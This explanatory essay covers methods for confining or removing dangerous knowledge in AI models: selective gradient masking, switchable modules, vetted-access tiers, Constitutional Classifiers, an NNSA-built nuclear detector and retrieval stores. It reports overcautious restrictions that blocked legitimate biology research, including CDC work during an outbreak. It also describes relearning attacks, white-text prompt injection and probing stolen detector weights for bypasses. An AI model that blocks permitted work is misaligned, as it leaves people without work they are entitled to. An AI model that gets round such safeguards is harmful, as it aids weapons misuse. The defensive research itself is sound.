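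Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. If the removable weights have already learned some virology from labelled pages, they might raise the probability of the next word on an unlabelled page from 0.2 to 0.9. The push at the output to raise it further would then fall from 0.8 to 0.1, leaving the shared weights much less to learn. In one experiment, the team steered only the word "California" into a single number in the model's internal activity, but that number also came to represent Oregon, Sacramento and other related words.

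Shilov and colleagues measured how much a model retains from text that the labels miss. They trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine Spanish to a removable part of the model. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they removed that part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it. Larger models retained less, but the researchers tested only models with 8 million to 64 million weights.

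The evidence for the mechanism is less clear. Unlabelled Spanish text changed the removable weights much more than English text did, as absorption predicts. But both languages changed the shared weights by similar amounts, so the size of a change doesn't fully explain where the knowledge ends up. The researchers suspect that the direction of the change matters too.

For a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. Articles on other subjects also contain some biology, so the labels were imperfect without any help. The method left the model worse at biology than a strict filter that also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Yet the model remained better than the strictly filtered one at those neighbouring subjects. In return, general learning slowed by about 5 or 6%.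 The researchers then fine-tuned each model until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything:

| Method | Fine-tuning steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker would need about two-thirds as much biology text as the model's developer had, which is close to teaching the subject from scratch. But these models were too small for a meaningful score on WMDP, and the team measured only how well the models predicted text.

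### A switch for each subject

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe the method behind Anthropic's post about an off switch for dual-use knowledge. Each layer has a large core that always runs, plus a small module for each dangerous subject:

output = core(x) + m₁ module₁(x) + m₂ module₂(x) + …

Each m is 1 when the developer switches its module on and 0 when it is off. A virology text always trains the virology module, but it trains the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Training the core more often teaches the model more virology but also puts more of that knowledge in the core, where the developer can't remove it.

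The main model had 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each module can be switched on or off, which gives 16 combinations, so a hospital could have a model with virology but not nuclear physics. The team compared five of these combinations with five models trained on filtered data and got similar results with a fifth of the training computation. A model with several modules on at once still did well in virology. When the team instead used a small set of added weights for each subject, switching on several sets made the model worse.

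Roland and colleagues express results as a compute ratio, where 0.6 means that the model predicts text on a subject as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. When half the training data had no labels, the ratio on forbidden subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering, so the modules removed much more knowledge. A ratio of 0.60 implies less remaining knowledge than it may seem to, because much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is ordinary English. In tests on children's stories, even perfect filtering left a ratio of about 0.65 for one forbidden topic.

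Roland and colleagues' relearning test is less convincing. Their modular model resisted relearning about as well as a filtered model and much better than one treated with unlearning, but the attack used only about half a million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used about 600 times as many to attack their filtered models. Roland and colleagues describe their attacker as limited and expect more data to restore part of the knowledge. They trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, with only one run at each of the two largest sizes.

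The researchers also don't know how post-training would affect the separation. This is a serious gap because every chatbot goes through post-training, and fine-tuning on ordinary conversations might move some knowledge from the modules into the core. Removable weights can't separate subjects that use the same knowledge, and they give no protection if someone steals the complete model. A developer who releases the weights publicly would have to remove the modules first.

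### A second model for registered users

In his reply to Wei, O'Brien suggested a simpler arrangement. A developer would pretrain one model on filtered data and make two copies of it after midtraining. More than 99% of users would get a general model with perhaps as much biology as a first-year doctoral student knows. The other copy would train further on the documents the filter had removed, plus other sensitive material, and only people who had registered in advance, such as biologists, could use it.

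Roland and colleagues tested something close to this. They trained a model on general text, then fine-tuned a full copy for each dangerous subject, mixing in some of the general text so the copy wouldn't forget it. The copies did about as well as models trained on filtered data, though the developer would have to keep a separate model running for each subject even if few people used it. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that knowledge added after pretraining may not work as well as knowledge present throughout training, so specialists might get a somewhat weaker model than one trained on unfiltered data.

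OpenAI already vets some users. It introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and in April it added higher tiers for people who can show that they defend computer systems. The highest tiers get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model OpenAI fine-tuned for additional cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and describes the change as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the company wants objective criteria so that small organisations can qualify as well as large ones.

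OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* still prohibits approved users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and running destructive or unauthorised tests. OpenAI asks members of a related programme for businesses for more information about themselves and their work, but its *Request Daybreak Access* says the company doesn't expect this to prevent all misuse.

OpenAI lets vetted organisations use its main models for biology, as its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* explains, and offers some of them GPT-Rosalind, a model built for the life sciences. It also pays for trusted developers of biological defences to use GPT-Rosalind, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program, and Google DeepMind vets users too, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*.

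These programmes resemble O'Brien's plan in who gets access, but they leave the knowledge in the model. Anthropic's programme gives scientists its existing models with looser safeguards. A person who gets past the stricter safeguards on the same model may therefore receive much the same help as an approved scientist. Under O'Brien's plan, that person would reach a model that had never learned the subject. However, loosening safeguards is much quicker because a company can approve a laboratory without training another model.

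Vetting also assumes that a company can tell who is safe. O'Brien's plan works best if the people who need dangerous biology are a small group of scientists and the risk comes from everyone else. But Anthropic banned accounts over biological work that worried it, and the people involved were "working scientists" whom it did not accuse of intending harm, according to Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*. In a case from Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, a researcher asked for help with a grant proposal to make a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible. Such work can lead to vaccines, and the researcher might well have passed an identity check, so a company may have to judge projects as well as people.

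Drug companies and universities already do some of this judging. The Irish Times reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested relying on drug companies' existing rules for dangerous material. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, a US think tank, points to the precedent of human genome data, which researchers must apply to use. These precedents suggest that vetting can work for institutions, but they help less with independent security researchers, who have no employer to vouch for them.

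### What general restrictions cost researchers

When Anthropic released Fable 5, it deliberately used a detector to send almost all biology questions to Opus 5, a less capable model. The company narrowed the detector in August 2026, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced the switches to Opus 5 by about 85% in its tests. The change mostly helped people who wanted to understand a symptom or a laboratory result. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that professional biologists and drug developers couldn't yet use Fable 5 for their work.

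Restrictions may also have harmed public health. Digital Trends, summarising a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, reports that Claude's restrictions interfered with researchers' work at the CDC, the US public-health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak. This second-hand report doesn't say how long the delay was or whether the researchers found another way. But restrictions do the most harm in situations like this, because people trying to contain an outbreak can't wait weeks for a company to approve them.

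Anthropic defends the strict launch by arguing that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. It also says that Fable 5 could give someone planning an attack help that they couldn't find anywhere else. Whether the restrictions are worth their drawbacks depends largely on that claim. Guerra's team tested several open-weight models and found that their capabilities were comparable to those of leading closed models, and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. If an attacker can get equivalent help from an open model, restrictions on a closed one mainly affect people who obey the rules. If Fable 5 is far ahead in the biology relevant to an attack, the restrictions also delay attackers.

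An open model might explain a published method well but be worse at solving problems with a new one. Researchers could test this by giving approved biologists the restricted model, the unrestricted model and the best open model, and measuring how much progress they make with each on real but harmless projects. If the restricted model was much less useful than the open one, the restriction would be hard to defend.

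Guerra favours managed access over blanket bans and says that safeguards will work only if they leave models useful for beneficial research. She makes a similar case about biological data in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). She calls for large projects to produce the data needed to cure diseases, with tiers of access that reserve the most easily misused datasets for legitimate scientists. Unlike a ban alone, this would give researchers something in return for the restrictions.

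### Detectors built from written rules

A detector lets a company use its knowledge of attacks to protect people without giving them that knowledge. The detectors around Fable 5 are what Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers. They start from a constitution, here a set of written rules about what a model may and may not help with. A language model writes examples of allowed and forbidden requests and answers, and Anthropic trains the detector to tell them apart. The harmful examples are synthetic, which is useful because real requests for help with a weapon are rare and because the company can produce many wordings of the same request.

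The rules also make the detector easier to correct. To narrow the detector around Fable 5, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training data from the new rules and retrained the detector. This took several weeks, which is slower than adding an entry to a catalogue but much faster than pretraining a new model.

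Anthropic deliberately sets the boundary so that the detector also blocks some requests that are very probably harmless. This safety margin catches more disguised attacks, but it is also why some students and doctors get the weaker model. Government institutes in the United States and the United Kingdom looked for harmful requests that the detector missed. They tested several versions before Anthropic used them on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says their findings led to improvements.

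Because a detector is a model trained on harmful examples, its weights need protection too. Someone who stole them could privately test thousands of phrasings until one got past the detector. A company that filtered dangerous knowledge out of all its models could not use them to write convincing harmful examples for training the detector. It would have to keep one knowledgeable model for that purpose or ask specialists to write the examples.

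Removable weights might one day help detect misuse. Cloud and colleagues suggest monitoring how active the reserved part of the network is while the model works. If the virology part became very active during a conversation about gardening, the system could stop and check the user's permission. The researchers have not shown that this catches real misuse.

### A nuclear detector without the secrets

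A detector for conversations about nuclear weapons is especially hard to build because much of what it should recognise is secret. Anthropic built one with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment to see what they would reveal. They then wrote a list of signs that separate a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a classification level that allowed them to give it to Anthropic without sharing the more sensitive knowledge behind it.

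Anthropic couldn't give the government users' conversations to check the detector's results. Instead, it took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of synthetic ones, some worrying and some harmless. It ran the detector on them and sent the results to the agency, which checked the labels. They repeated this until both were satisfied. The agency's knowledge therefore shaped the detector through a list and a set of corrections, without anyone outside the agency seeing the details.

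In preliminary tests, the detector caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since every error was a missed worrying prompt, about 73% of the test prompts must have been worrying (3.8 divided by 5.2). The share is much lower in real traffic, where conversations about nuclear weapons are rare and most of them are innocent.

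Zero false alarms is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A detector that wrongly flags 3% of harmless prompts would have about a 9% chance of flagging none of those 80. In a system with millions of users, a 3% error rate would produce many false alarms.

When Anthropic used the detector on a share of Claude's real traffic, it raised some false alarms about conversations on events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The detector also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Their prompts were a better test than the synthetic ones, though a careful attacker would avoid writing such deliberately alarming prompts.

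The experience is consistent with Chen and colleagues' suspicion that their filter did worse on real web pages than on documents Claude had written. Synthetic examples are good for teaching a detector to distinguish harmful from harmless content, but developers need real traffic to find out how often the detector is wrong. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, so other companies could work with the agency to build similar detectors.

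### Searching a catalogue at the time of use

A searchable store is the only one of the four places that someone can update without training anything. Suppose the hotel files its malicious email there, with a note on what happened and how to spot the next one. When a strange message arrives, an analyst asks a model about it, and software adds the few entries that best match the question to the prompt. The model compares the two emails and points out that both hide an instruction in white text. Its weights don't change, and the next user's conversation won't contain the entry. MITRE's ATLAS could supply general descriptions to go with the details in the hotel's store.

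O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can also use the missing information when the prompt includes it. A developer can therefore give everyone the same filtered model and give only approved defenders access to a store of that information. A hotel employee who changes jobs loses access to the store when the hotel closes her account.

The store protects knowledge only as long as the attacker can't get it elsewhere, because a model that can use a dangerous document from the store can also use one that an attacker pastes in. Shilov and colleagues expect removable weights to have the same problem, and see their method as one layer of defence among several. Restricting the store achieves almost nothing for a technique on a public website, but it achieves a good deal for an unpublished incident report, which the attacker would need to obtain before any model could explain it.

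A store therefore works well for an organisation's internal records and less well for dangerous science that is already public. A detector around the general model can partly make up for this by checking the documents in a prompt as well as the question. But a vaccine researcher and an attacker could paste in the same virology paper, so the detector would also need information about who the user is.

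A store also can't fully replace training. It helps an analyst when a new attack resembles an old one closely enough for the search to find it. If the next attacker hides the instruction in an attachment's file name, a search for white text may return nothing useful, but a detector trained on many kinds of hidden instruction might still flag it. The store and the detector work better together, because new records can go into the store the day they arrive and reviewed ones can go into the detector's next round of training.

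### When published attacks become training data

Defenders get much of their threat knowledge from researchers who break into systems with permission and publish how they did it. Developers now train AI models on these public blog posts, code and conference talks. In the past, a less experienced attacker who read about a new technique had to set up a laboratory, fix mistakes and practise, which gave defenders time to prepare. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell, who leads the company's simulated attacks, argues that a decent model removes much of that delay.

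The security profession has long argued about publishing attack tools. Critics point out that criminals and governments soon start using them, and Fussell cites Mimikatz, which became common in state-backed break-ins almost immediately after its release. Supporters answer that defenders need the same tools to test their systems, and that capable attackers will discover the techniques anyway and keep them secret. Fussell thinks publication has usually done more good than harm, but doubts this will last. He expects the most advanced work to move to private forums, and notes that some speakers already describe a technique without releasing all the code.

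He offers no measurements, and his company sells security services, so it may lose less than others if knowledge moves into private circles. He acknowledges that newcomers would find it harder to learn the trade, and that companies that build detection software from public research would have to find partners who share privately. The hotel would probably be worse off, since nobody is likely to invite it to a private forum.

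The case for publishing an attack is strongest when many people have to repair their own systems. If an attack works on every agent that reads email, thousands of organisations need to know about it, and any forum big enough to include them all would probably leak. Keeping a flaw secret is easier to justify when one company can fix it for everybody, at least until it has done so.

Models can also learn about a published attack outside training. A single blog post has a small effect on a model's weights, but an agent with web search can read it the day it is published. Filtering all such posts out of pretraining would therefore slow attackers less than Fussell's argument suggests, and would also take the knowledge away from defenders who use the same model. Keeping the post private prevents models from learning from it through either training or search, but also keeps it from defenders.

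Researchers could measure how much published details help a model carry out an attack. They would choose techniques published after the model's training ended and ask it to carry them out on an isolated test network, first with no description, then with a written description, and finally with the code as well. If the description alone helped little but the code helped a lot, authors could keep publishing descriptions and advice on detection while giving the code only to people they had vetted. If the model did just as well without the description, withholding the description would mostly hurt defenders.
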